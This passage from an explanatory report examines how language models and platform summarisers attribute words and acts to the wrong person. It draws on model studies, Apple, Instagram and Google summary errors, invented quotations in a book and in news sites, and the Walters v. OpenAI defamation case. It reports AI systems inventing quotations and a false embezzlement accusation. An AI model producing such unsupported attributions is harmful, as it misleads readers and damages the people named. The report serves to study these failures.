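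In a further test, Longpre and colleagues varied the fame of the substitute. They sorted the people in Wikidata, a public database, into five groups by Wikipedia page views and put a name from each group into the same passage. The more popular the new name was compared with the old one, the more often T5 copied it from the passage. With a less popular name, T5 more often gave the original answer or something else. It therefore followed its source more readily when the source named someone famous, as prominence drift requires. Prominence drift would also require the name it wrote instead to be more famous than the one in the passage.

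The effect appeared only with questions from the training set and new questions whose answers had occurred there. With unfamiliar answers, fame did not predict the model's behaviour well. This suggests that T5 learned to neglect its source largely because of how the researchers had trained it on questions. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), a follow-up, traces the memorisation almost entirely to this last stage of training. Longpre and colleagues also found that adding altered passages to the training set cut the ratio for new questions with familiar answers from 27.1% to 1.9%.

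### Newer and larger models

Current models follow a clear source text much better. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on short texts about ordinary people who shared a name with one of 995 public figures. In one version, the text contradicted the public figure's biography, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. In another, it gave only a detail such as joining a choir. The models had to state the person's occupation, age group, country and gender using only what the text said or clearly implied, and could answer that a detail was impossible to determine.

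When the text contradicted what the three models had learned about the celebrity, none of them ever gave the learned answer. But when the text left these details out, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for a famous name than for an invented one, the age group 14.9 points more often, and the country 6.8 points more often. It did this only with names it had recognised in a separate test. Of these answers, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, but none had any support in the text.

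This is the result expected from the odds, since the prior determines the answer unless clear evidence outweighs it. The other two models mostly avoided the error by declining to answer, an option that the two-name calculation leaves out. Fame still had some influence on Gemini, though. When Wang and Song asked for a leadership rating from 1 to 10 based on a thin job application, a famous name raised Gemini's rating by 0.28 points and Luna's by 0.22.

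The texts were short and usually about one person, so they seldom contained a second name to confuse with the first. In a summary, Luna's error would most likely lead to namesake merging, where the choir's new member is described as a film star with the same name.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and made copies with fictitious names, numbers and dates. Nine models answered the same kinds of question about both versions, and all nine did worse on the fictitious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, dropped from 95.7% to 92.3%.

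Familiar names therefore seem to help a model keep track of a text. But the models rarely erred by repeating facts from the real article. When they got a reasoning question about a fictitious version wrong, only 1.0% to 3.2% of their answers matched the fact from the real article.

That rate is low partly because a text with every name and date changed contains few reminders of the original. By contrast, a council transcript with a famous mayor and an unknown official mixes familiar and unfamiliar names. Tighidet and colleagues also tried mixed texts, and accuracy was usually lowest when they had replaced about half of the entities. The copying rates are for the fully fictitious texts, so it is unclear whether the extra errors came from familiar names displacing the new ones.

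These results bear on another claim by Zhang and colleagues, that larger models overshadow more. In their experiments, *R* rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress what they learn more efficiently and so merge rare associations into common ones. But their largest model had only 13 billion parameters, and the models came from several families that differed in more than size.

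Older tests partly support this. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, the memorisation ratio on familiar answers rose from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Shwartz and colleagues gave GPT-2 models only the first name of a person in the news. The smallest model added that person's surname for 22.5% of the people tested, and the largest for 50.7%. But when the sentence about CNN came before the name, the two models were almost equal, at 63.4% and 62.0%.

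The recent evidence does not support a general rule. *MemoReason* includes two OpenAI models from 2025 that differ mainly in size:

| Measure | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with real names | 90.8% | 93.7% |
| Accuracy with fictitious names | 87.7% | 90.3% |
| Drop in percentage points | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Wrong reasoning answers that matched the remembered fact | 2.2% | 1.3% |

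The drop is about the same for both. The difference in the last row is only a handful of answers, so it does not show that the larger model copies less, but there is no sign that it copies more. In Wang and Song's three models, which are probably far larger than any that Zhang and colleagues trained, memory never overrode a contradictory text.

Both sets of findings could be right. A larger model may have a stronger prior and also make better use of its source, so both ratios in the formula grow. The overshadowing law describes recall without a source text, and nobody seems to have measured *R* in the largest current models. For summaries, where the model has a source, model size looks like a poor predictor of which name the model will write.

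### Familiar names and the decision to answer

Fame may also affect whether a model answers at all. In 2025, researchers studying the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, traced part of this process. They identified *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a recognisable concept. One group of features leads the model to reply that it can't answer. These are active by default when someone asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them.

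The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but said it had no record of Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise. When the researchers artificially strengthened the features for known answers, the model named a sport for Batkin too.

The same process can produce a misattribution. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a landmark paper on image recognition that other people had written. When asked about a less famous researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name one. Some of the model's features for familiar names were weakly active in Karpathy's case, and when the researchers studying the model suppressed them strongly enough, it declined to answer. The model had apparently treated the familiar name as evidence that it could recall his papers.

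This could make wrong answers favour famous people even when the model is not choosing between two names, because it guesses about people it recognises and does not answer about others. But the researchers often had to change the features far beyond their normal strength to see an effect, and strengthening the features for unknown names did not stop the model from answering about Jordan. The model was also answering from memory about a name the user had supplied, so the results do not show that a summariser would replace "Ruiz" with "Holt".

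### Causes that do not require fame

An incorrect speaker label can credit Holt with Ruiz's proposal before the summariser receives the text, and it would do so even if Ruiz were famous and Holt unknown.

An unresolved pronoun can cause the same error. If the transcript contains "her proposal" and the model connects "her" to the wrong woman, it can misattribute the proposal without any prior about either name.

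Long inputs create a third problem. Some software divides a long transcript into parts, summarises each one and then combines the results. If the first part introduces Ruiz and the second contains only "her proposal" and Holt's reply, Holt is the only woman named in the second part, and the model may attribute the proposal to her. Even if the transcript isn't divided, a model may fail to use a sentence from early in the meeting.

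Models also pick wrong names from a text when they can't write a remembered one. Longpre and colleagues tested a version of RoBERTa that could only copy words from the passage. On questions it had previously got right, it almost never gave the original answer after a substitution, but it gave some third answer at least 15% of the time. In a sample of 40 such answers, 65% were unrelated pieces of the passage. For example, a model asked for the number of farmers can give the number of agricultural workers.

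These causes can still favour the mayor. She chairs the meeting and speaks most often, so she is the person most likely to share a badly cut segment with Ruiz and to be mentioned just before an ambiguous "she". This advantage comes from her prominence in the transcript, so an unknown chair would benefit just as much.

The preference for a better-known name can also come from the search that runs before the summariser starts. In *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, Chen, Gudipati and colleagues gave search systems questions about entities that share a name, and the systems did significantly worse on the rarer entities. If a search for Ana Ruiz returns only pages about a famous namesake, an answer faithful to those pages will describe the wrong woman.

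### How to tell the causes apart

The paired transcripts that could reveal prominence drift could also separate its causes, if the two versions differed only in which person had which name. Holt would become the official and Ruiz the mayor, while the faulty speaker labels, the pronouns and the rest of the text stayed the same. If a prior for Holt's name causes the errors, they should nearly disappear after the swap, because the prior would then favour the right answer. If labels, pronouns or lost text cause them, the summaries should still wrongly credit the mayor, now called Ruiz, about as often as before.

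The odds show why the exchange is necessary. The table gives the probability of the wrong name for two priors and two levels of clarity.

| Prior | Support in the transcript for the right name | Wrong name when Ruiz proposed the cut | Wrong name when Holt proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1 for Holt | 1,000 to 1 | 4.8% | 0.002% |
| 50 to 1 for Holt | 20 to 1 | 71% | 0.1% |
| Even | 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
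| Even | 20 to 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The error rate for Ruiz's proposals is 4.8% both with a strong prior and a clear transcript and with no prior and a vague transcript. The error rates for Holt's proposals differ between these two cases. PopMCQ and AttriBench can't be used for this comparison because neither puts the same act under both names in a source text.

The table also shows that the causes can reinforce each other. A vaguer transcript raises the error rate for Ruiz's proposals from 0.1% to 4.8% if the prior is even, but from 4.8% to 71% if it favours Holt. Researchers would therefore also need to vary the transcript, for example by correcting the labels, replacing pronouns with full names or cutting the irrelevant hours. If the errors disappeared in clean transcripts and strongly favoured Holt in messy ones, both explanations would be partly right.

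Models also form associations with roles. For example, a model may associate budget proposals with mayors, whatever their names. Exchanging the names would leave this association with the mayor's office, so any errors it caused would look like the result of a fault in the transcript. Removing the job titles from some versions would show whether the association matters. Researchers could also measure each name's prior without the transcript, as Ladhak and colleagues did for nationalities, and check whether errors increase with it.

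A model's internal activity may eventually provide another test. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) compares cases where a model has to recall a name with cases where it can take the name from a passage, and reports that the activity increasingly differs between them in the model's middle and upper layers. A detector based on this difference might explain a single wrong name, whereas exchanging names requires many summaries. It would work best for names that are absent from the source. Holt's name is in the transcript, so even if a strong prior led the model to choose her, the activity might look like ordinary copying.

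## How platforms spread a wrong name

A wrong name in meeting notes may reach only the people who receive them, but platforms publish summaries to a much wider audience. Instagram writes titles for its users' posts, Google writes headlines for news stories, and iPhones condense the alerts from news apps. These are examples of *generated metadata*, the titles, descriptions, tags, chapter names or alerts that a platform's model writes about someone else's content.

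The person who made the content usually did not write or request this text, but it appears beside their name or logo. Readers may therefore attribute its wording to them, even if every name in it is right.

### From a post to a search result

Suppose Ana Ruiz posts an untitled clip of her own speech to the council. The platform's model titles it "Mayor Holt Proposes Library Cut", and a search engine copies that title into its results. A blogger sees the result, doesn't watch the clip, and writes that Holt proposed the cut. The next day, a chatbot finds the blog and names Holt in an answer.

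| Step | Who can see the wrong name | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's model writes the title | The platform, and anyone who inspects the page's code | The platform |
| A search engine lists the page | Anyone who searches for it | The platform, or the search engine if it replaces the title |
| The blogger repeats the name | Readers of the blog | The blogger |
| A chatbot uses the blog | The person who asked | The chatbot's developer, or the blogger for future answers |

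Ruiz would recognise the mistake at once, but at each of these steps she can only find the copies and ask someone else to change them.

Instagram provides a real example of the first two steps. In December 2025, 404 Media's *Instagram Is Generating Inaccurate SEO Bait for Your Posts* revealed that the platform was writing headlines for posts without telling users. Engadget's *Instagram is generating SEO-bait headlines for its users' posts* describes a case with a wrong name. Sam Chapman, an Engadget editor, had posted about Bloomhunter, a board game he created. The generated description called it Floramino, a different game, and praised Floramino's demo. Unless Chapman's post mentioned Floramino, the model took the name from outside it.

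Other titles had the right names but odd wording. When a library in Massachusetts advertised a reading of a book by the novelist Jeff VanderMeer, Instagram gave the post a title inviting people to join him on a "Thrilling Beachside Adventure". Brian Dang, a cosplayer, objected that such titles can describe people in ways they would never describe themselves.

Users could easily miss these titles because they were in the page's code and appeared only in search results. According to Pixel Envy's *Generative Clickbait, Brought to You by Google and Meta*, Google told 404 Media that it had not written the titles and was taking the text directly from Instagram. If Chapman had noticed the wrong name on Google and complained there, he would have reached a company that had only copied it from Instagram.

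Meta, which owns Instagram, told Engadget that it had recently begun using AI to write titles for search results and that the titles might not always be accurate. It did not announce any change. Users could stop search engines from listing their posts, but this seemed to apply to all their posts, so avoiding one wrong title meant becoming harder to find. It is unclear how long the description of Chapman's game had been online.

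### Alerts that differ from phone to phone

In December 2024, Apple introduced a feature in the UK that uses a model to condense a user's missed alerts into one message. On 3 January 2025, some users of the BBC Sport app read: "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish and had not come out as gay. According to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*, the message appeared to come from a story about Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian player, and how his openness had affected the sport.

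The model attached Reis da Silva's nationality and sexuality to Nadal, a far more famous player. If none of the alerts mentioned Nadal, his name must have come from the model's training. But the software condenses several alerts at once, so the name could have come from an alert about another story.

Most of the other Apple errors that made the news misreported events rather than naming the wrong person. One message announced that the darts player Luke Littler had won a world championship before he had played the final. Another turned an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu into "Netanyahu arrested" (Willison, 2024, *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*). A third falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself.

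Willison understood that a small Apple model wrote these summaries on the phone itself. According to the BBC, most people's summaries were probably unique because each phone received a different combination of alerts. Apple therefore had no shared copy to correct, whereas a newspaper can correct a headline on its website for all later readers. Although the summaries appeared beside its logo, the BBC had to rely on users to notice errors and tell it about them. Users could also report a summary to Apple, which did not disclose how many had done so.

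The BBC complained in December about the Mangione message, so Apple knew of the problem before the Nadal message. Apple first responded in January, promising an update that would make clearer when its software had written a summary, as quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025). Readers can learn from such a label that software wrote the text, but not that Nadal is the wrong name. Later that month, Apple turned the feature off for news and entertainment apps and put the summaries for other apps in italics, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

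The suspension lasted until September 2025. In *AI summaries reactivated*, heise reports that news summaries returned with the iPhone's iOS 26 update, although the BBC had asked Apple not to bring them back. Users could now choose whether to get summaries for news and entertainment apps, and the labels were somewhat clearer. But the model still received only the short text of each alert and could not open the article to check a name.

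More recent tests suggest that Apple's model still makes unfounded guesses about who did what. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested it on 70,000 texts about people at work in which a pronoun was ambiguous. In 77% of the summaries, the model tied the pronoun to a specific profession, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. In 900 other ambiguous texts, it invented an association 15% of the time, compared with 6% for Gemma 3 1B, a Google model about a third of its size. The texts were ambiguous by design, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary alerts, but they suggest what the model might do with an alert too short to make clear who "she" is.

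### Headlines under another outlet's name

Google has changed the titles of web pages in its search results for years. Pixel Envy's *In a 'Test', Google Is Automatically Rewriting News Headlines in Its Search* cites a report in the trade publication Search Engine Land that Google changed 76% of the titles supplied by websites in early 2025. A changed title can be accurate, so 76% is not an error rate.

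In late 2025, Google began testing AI-written headlines in Discover, a personalised news feed on phones. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) explains that these headlines apply to "trending topics", which several outlets have covered. The model writes one headline for the whole topic, but the feed shows it with one outlet's picture and a link to that outlet's story.

Some of these headlines were wrong. "Steam Machine price revealed" appeared on an Ars Technica story that gave no price, according to Android Authority. Another read "US reverses foreign drone ban", although the PCMag article below it reported the opposite, as CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) points out. (CJR is the Columbia Journalism Review.)

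Readers could misattribute both headlines to a publication, though neither headline names the wrong person. Someone who scrolls past the second one could reasonably tell a friend that PCMag had reported the end of the ban. The clues that PCMag didn't write it are small. The top of a trending topic shows up to three icons and a label such as "Android Authority +11" instead of a single outlet's name, and there is no Follow button. Readers have to tap that label to find the original headlines.

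PCMag can correct its own article but not the headline Google shows above it. Google first called these headlines a small experiment, but in January 2026 it confirmed that it would keep them, because they had done well on "user satisfaction".

Google ran a similar experiment in ordinary search results but has not made it permanent. In March 2026, The Verge, a technology news site, found that Google had replaced its headline "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible" with "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Google told CJR that a language model had written the new headline from text in the article, and that it had no plans to expand the feature. The new headline contained no wrong name, but The Verge's readers would have assumed that the site's staff wrote it.

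Southern (2026) reports in *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing* that Google now advises websites to check AI-generated content by hand, including titles, image descriptions and other metadata. An outlet that follows this advice still has no chance to check a headline that Google writes for it.

### Summaries of research papers

In December 2025, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) added AI summaries to the pages of papers in its Digital Library. At first, visitors saw the AI summary by default and had to select a tab to read the authors' abstract. Nelson, a member of the library's board, writes in *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?* (2026) that the board had not known this would happen.

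The case is about who wrote the summary. Nelson does not report any wrong names in the summaries, but readers expect the text in that position to be the authors' own. After authors complained, the library soon went back to showing their abstracts first. It kept the AI summaries but labelled them and added the date each was generated.

A paper's authors are the people best able to spot a mistake in such a summary. Nelson suggests that experts judge AI summaries of their own work harshly but are more forgiving about unfamiliar fields, where they would be least likely to notice a result credited to the wrong team. He proposed letting people edit the summaries, as they can on Wikipedia. He argues that asking authors for permission would not be enough, because the library's papers go back to the 1950s and many of their authors can no longer be reached.

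ACM also generates podcasts, each an artificial interview based on all the papers from one conference session, according to the Library of the University of Latvia's *ACM Digital Library AI Summary and AI Podcasts*. Because a podcast combines several papers, it could credit one team's finding to another more easily than a summary of a single paper could. This risk is a reason to check the podcasts, but it doesn't show that they contain such errors.

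Video descriptions are also hard to check, because the reader has to watch the video. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a test in which Sim, Eiger and Kohno asked two consumer AI systems for factual summaries of two nearly identical 25-second animations of a car hitting a pedestrian. Of the 20 summaries, 19 left out the collision. This suggests that a description can miss the main event even in a very short clip. It does not show how often a video platform's descriptions name the wrong person, because the error was an omission and the researchers requested the summaries themselves.

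Corrections can be slow when a company summarises someone else's work. One involving the academic publisher Elsevier took weeks, according to Times Higher Education's *AI summary 'trashed author's work' and took weeks to be corrected*. Elsevier replied that the text was part of a short trial, was clearly labelled as AI and linked to its sources, and that the company had removed it when the trial ended.

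A publisher that summarises its own articles is in a better position because it controls both the article and the summary and can correct the page itself. Bloomberg News began publishing such summaries in January 2025 and had to add notices to several articles because the summaries were wrong, according to Communications of the ACM's *Bloomberg's Use of AI Summaries for Articles Leads to Numerous Corrections*.

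### From summaries to quotations

A wrong attribution lasts longer once a writer puts it in a book or news story. Readers then see a human author's name on the text, and often quotation marks around the words.

Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI in journalism* that The New York Times published an AI summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, as a quotation from him. The summary may have described his position fairly, but the newspaper misattributed its wording to him.

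The same newspaper had recently exposed false quotations in a book. Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, about AI's effects on truth, came out in May 2026. In Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, he puts the number of quotations that did not stand up at 26. The Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, a reprint of the original New York Times report, gives details of several:

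| Person quoted | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | She never said the words. |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | Two quotations credited to one of her books do not appear in it. |
| Meredith Broussard, professor | The words are hers, but they come from a radio interview, not the book he cited. |
| Lee McIntyre, philosopher | The first part is accurate, but he did not say the second part in those words. |

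The 26 cases therefore include different kinds of error. Broussard's quotation is her own but is credited to the wrong work, while the quotation attributed to Swisher is invented.

Rosenbaum used ChatGPT and Claude to organise research, summarise documents and refine the language, and disclosed using both tools in the acknowledgments. He believes AI also "fixed" some quotations during editing. So some errors may have entered the book as summaries, and others may have been correct quotations until a model reworded them.

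The book went through five rounds of editing, with more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum says editing caught obvious errors such as dead links but missed some that read smoothly. A misattributed quotation can read smoothly, so the only reliable check is to find it in the original work or ask the speaker. The New York Times did this within a week of publication. Rosenbaum has since corrected Swisher's quotation in a new edition and confirmed the wording with her, but he can't change copies people already own.

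False quotations can also spread from one news story to the next. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, traced one attributed to its own Corynne McSherry. It first appeared on the technology site WinBuzzer on 26 June 2025, with a link to an article she never wrote. The same journalist repeated it in stories on 27 July and 27 August. When EFF contacted him, he admitted the quotation was false and blamed the AI tools he used for research and citations.

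He also told EFF that his tools seemed especially prone to inventing quotations from the group. This is one journalist's impression, so it is weak evidence. If he is right, one possible explanation is that EFF comments so often on privacy and copyright that models associate its name with stories on those subjects. They would then attribute invented quotations to EFF much as people attribute witty remarks to Churchill.

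EFF had mixed success in getting false quotations removed. The Arabian Post took down an article that quoted "Linh Nguyen", supposedly of EFF, after EFF contacted an editor. Two other outlets did not reply to its requests. One of them, WebProNews, later published another false quotation. An earlier WebProNews article disappeared from the site, but the Internet Archive still has a copy.

In June 2026, EFF reported that News-USA Today, a site unrelated to USA Today, had quoted five fictitious EFF experts in two months: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. After EFF tried to contact the site, the site published a story quoting a fictitious EFF executive director, "Jared Cohen". The speakers are invented, but their words are still presented as the position of a real organisation. EFF does not claim to know whether a model or a person made them up.

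### Three pages and one source

Repetition makes a wrong name more convincing, even when the repeated sources add no evidence. Suppose a resident finds three websites that name Holt as the person who proposed the budget cut, and each site would be ten times as likely to name her if she had proposed it than if Ruiz had. If the sites checked the facts independently, their combined evidence favours Holt by 1,000 to 1, but if the second and third copied the first, it favours her by only 10 to 1.

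The rule for combining evidence shows why. With *H* for "Holt proposed it", *R* for "Ruiz proposed it" and *E*₁, *E*₂ and *E*₃ for the three pages, the total weight of the evidence is

[*p*(*E*₁ | *H*) / *p*(*E*₁ | *R*)] × [*p*(*E*₂ | *E*₁, *H*) / *p*(*E*₂ | *E*₁, *R*)] × [*p*(*E*₃ | *E*₁, *E*₂, *H*) / *p*(*E*₃ | *E*₁, *E*₂, *R*)].

A site that copies the first page will name Holt whether or not she proposed the cut. The second and third ratios are therefore both 1, and the copies add no evidence that she proposed it. If someone at the second site had watched a recording of the meeting before repeating the name, that site's ratio would be higher than 1.

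Suppose the resident also finds the council's minutes, which name Ruiz, and treats them as favouring her 50 to 1. If the resident has no other reason to prefer either name, which one is more likely depends on where the websites got the name they give.

| Origin of the three pages | Evidence from the pages | Combined with the minutes | Probability that Holt proposed the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 1,000 to 1 for Holt | 20 to 1 for Holt | 95% |
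| One summary and two copies | 10 to 1 for Holt | 5 to 1 for Ruiz | 17% |

A resident who mistakes the copies for independent reports will reject the minutes, which are right. This is *false corroboration*.

Pages can also share an error without copying each other. If three sites give the same transcript to the same model, all three may publish the same wrong name. Something like this may have happened to Emily Bell, who directs the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. CJR's *When the Pink-Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* (2025) describes three websites that attributed invented remarks about Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia, to a "Dr. Emily Bell", though Bell has no doctorate.

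A reader who found all three could conclude that Bell had at least commented on Grokipedia, even if one site had garbled her words. The shared mistake about her title suggests a common origin, perhaps an earlier page or similar models, but does not prove one. The Tow Center has no reason to think that many people read the sites.

Copies of a text can also end up being used as evidence for it, which is called *circular citation*. Suppose Ruiz complains to the platform about the title of her clip. A moderator might search for the facts, find the blog and two sites that copied it, and leave the title unchanged, even though the blog's information came from that title.

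Readers can discover such a circle only if they can see where each page got its information, and search answers have often left this out. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed about 14,000 answers from eleven search models in March and April 2025. The two Gemini models gave no clickable source in 92% of their answers, compared with 25% for OpenAI's GPT-4o models and about 11% for Perplexity's Sonar models.

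Companies have since replaced many of these models. The answers also came through a service for developers, so people using the apps may have seen more links. In the EBU's test a few weeks later, however, the free Gemini app often gave no link to a specific page.

Links help only if the reader follows them back far enough. An answer that links to the blog and its two copies appears to have three sources. An automatic check that requires only one supporting page, like the one Xu and colleagues used, would also accept the copied error.

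### From copies to training data

Each of these cases shows part of the path a wrong name can take. Google confirmed that it copied Instagram's titles, the New York Times printed a summary as a quotation, and WinBuzzer used the same false quotation in three stories. None of the cases shows one wrong name passing from a platform's title to a news story and then into another model's answers.

Some wrong names may also reach the training text of later models, because developers collect much of that text from the web. A model could then repeat the error without finding it in a search. But a handful of copies would be a tiny share of trillions of tokens, and developers remove some low-quality pages and duplicates. News reports about an error also repeat the false claim, though usually alongside the correction. A model trained on coverage of the Nadal alert could learn the false association, the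 correction or both.

Researchers could use the OLMo models, whose training text is published, to test directly whether a misattribution spreads from web pages into language models. They could search the training text of successive versions for a false quotation with a known date, such as the one attributed to McSherry, and count the copies. They could then ask versions trained before and after that date who said it. If McSherry's name appeared only in the later versions' answers, and appeared more often when the training text contained more copies, that would be good evidence that the error had spread this way.

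## Effects on readers and on those named

The effects of a wrong name depend partly on what readers already know. Someone who missed the council meeting has only the summary. Ruiz's colleagues heard her propose the cut, so they can compare the summary with their memory of the meeting, though reading it may also change that memory.

### What eyewitnesses remember

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested this with the two car-crash animations whose collision nearly every AI summary left out. They first checked the summaries for errors, with ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarising both animations five times. According to SmarterArticles, each of the 20 summaries contained between seven and 21 mistakes, and on average they left out 51.6% of the central details. Thirteen had inaccuracies that the researchers classed as critical, and twelve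 added things that the animation did not show, such as extra pedestrians and vehicles. These figures come from one prompt and two very short clips, so they are not a general error rate for video summaries.

328 adults each watched one of the animations, which differed mainly in whether the car approached a stop sign or a yield sign (the American "give way"). Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary. Some summaries gave the right sign and others the wrong one. The participants then took a 12-question test with two options per question.

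Of the people who read an accurate summary, 83.6% picked the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. If the groups were about the same size, the margin of error on this 39-point gap is roughly ten points either way, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Participants remembered at least part of the scene, since 96.6% of answers about whether it took place by day or at night were correct.

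It is less clear what happened to their memories. Guessing would produce about 50% correct answers, and fully accepting the misleading summary would produce almost none. The 44.8% probably reflects a mixture of people who still remembered the right sign, people who now remembered the wrong one, and people who were unsure and either guessed or trusted the text. The accurate summaries may also have helped by reminding people of the right sign shortly before the test. In that case, the misleading summaries caused only part of the 39-point gap.

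The researchers made the misleading summaries by editing AI-written text so that it described the other sign. This made the comparison cleaner, but the experiment does not show how strongly the models' own mistakes would affect memory. People who had watched a collision might find it easier to reject a summary with no collision than one with the wrong road sign.

Sim and colleagues' participants read the summary just before the test, which may have strengthened its effect. In a 1978 study that SmarterArticles describes, Loftus, Miller and Burns showed people slides of a similar accident and then gave some of them false information about the sign. The false information impaired memory more when people received it just before the memory test than straight after the slides.

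*Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that participants accepted the false detail equally often whether they were told that AI or a person had written the summary. Their trust in AI and their familiarity with it made no difference either. This weakens the case for relying on the people at a meeting to catch errors in its notes. The stakes are higher in police work, where AI systems increasingly write incident reports (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, 2026). An officer who reads a draft with the wrong name could later repeat that name in court and sincerely believe it.

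That assumes the effect extends from road signs to names, but Sim and colleagues tested a visual detail, not who said or did something. The effect could be stronger for names, because people can remember a remark clearly and be unsure who made it. It could also be weaker in a small team whose members know each other's views, because a swap would seem odd. Researchers could test this by showing people a recorded council debate and giving half of them a summary that swaps Holt's and Ruiz's names.

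### Readers who were not there

Most people who read a news summary did not witness the event, so they have no memory of it to distort or to check the summary against. Scepticism may not help them much. In the *First Impressions* (2026) experiment, participants ranked AI summaries below user reviews and said they sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it as such. Summaries often influenced even people who had marked them as unhelpful. People who read news summaries may also underestimate how much a summary has shaped their opinion, although finding out who proposed a budget cut is different from reading reviews.

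Some readers do not notice that they are reading an AI summary. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 387 of 2,004 participants (19%) were wrong about whether their page of search results included one. This figure includes both people who overlooked a summary and people who thought they had seen one when there was none. The label was in fairly small type, and the researchers suggest that people who know little about AI may have mistaken the summary for an ordinary part of the page.

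Readers could catch some wrong names by following the links, but hardly any do. The Next Web's *A German court says Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* mentions studies in which barely 1% of users clicked a source in an AI Overview.

### Blame for publishers

A publisher can lose trust because of an error it did not make. A BBC survey of UK adults, published in October 2025 alongside the EBU's results on AI assistants, found that people blame news providers as well as AI developers for errors in AI news summaries. Just over a third of adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Someone who trusts the summariser has reason to suspect that an error came from the newspaper.

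That suspicion is sometimes justified, because a faithful summary repeats the newspaper's own mistakes. Suppose the *Gazette* names the wrong person in 1% of its stories, and a summariser introduces a wrong name into another 4%. The *Gazette* would be responsible for about one in five of the wrong names that readers see. To find out who made a particular mistake, a reader has to check the original article.

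How a platform presents a summary probably affects whom readers blame for any errors. Apple's false alerts appeared beside the BBC's logo, and an answer that begins "according to CBC News" explicitly names the broadcaster as the source.

The survey is good evidence of what people think about responsibility, but it does not measure how much trust a publisher loses after a particular error. To measure that, researchers could show people the same false alert with and without an outlet's logo, tell them about the error, and ask how much they trust the outlet.

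### What authors lose

Credit lets readers find an author's other work, gives the author something to show employers and funders, and identifies who should answer questions about the work. When a summary credits the wrong person, all of this goes to that person instead. For example, DeepSeek-V3 credited Kaplan with a paper by Yi Tay. Anyone who believed the answer would admire Kaplan for the work and hold him responsible for any flaws in it.

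If a summary leaves out who made a claim, nobody else gets the credit, but readers lose information they need to judge it. "The library will close by spring" is weaker evidence coming from Holt, who opposes the cut, than from an independent auditor. If the speaker later withdraws the claim, readers who never knew who made it are unlikely to learn of the retraction.

Names in the text of a summary matter more when few readers follow the links. If only one reader in a hundred opens the *Gazette*'s story, the link brings the paper and its reporter, Dana Webb, very little attention, but all hundred would see their names if the summary included them.

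Losing credit once could also make a person more likely to lose it again. Berman and colleagues found that models are better at identifying who wrote a quotation when the writer is already well known. Each article that credits Holt with Ruiz's idea makes Holt slightly more prominent, and the next model may be trained on it. This effect is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it, and authors seldom learn that a summary has left them out.

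### People and firms accused of what others did

A false accusation can harm the person named even if readers never learn where it came from. Several such accusations have led to lawsuits.

*Walters v. OpenAI* appears to have been the first lawsuit over a chatbot's allegedly defamatory output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). In 2023, a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a US gun rights group. ChatGPT wrote that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Cleary Gottlieb's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over ChatGPT Output* (2025) explains that Walters was never a party to that case. ChatGPT had made up both his involvement and the embezzlement accusation.

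Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia in June 2023. In January 2024, Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case (Brown and Hummel, 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*). But on 19 May 2025 she ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

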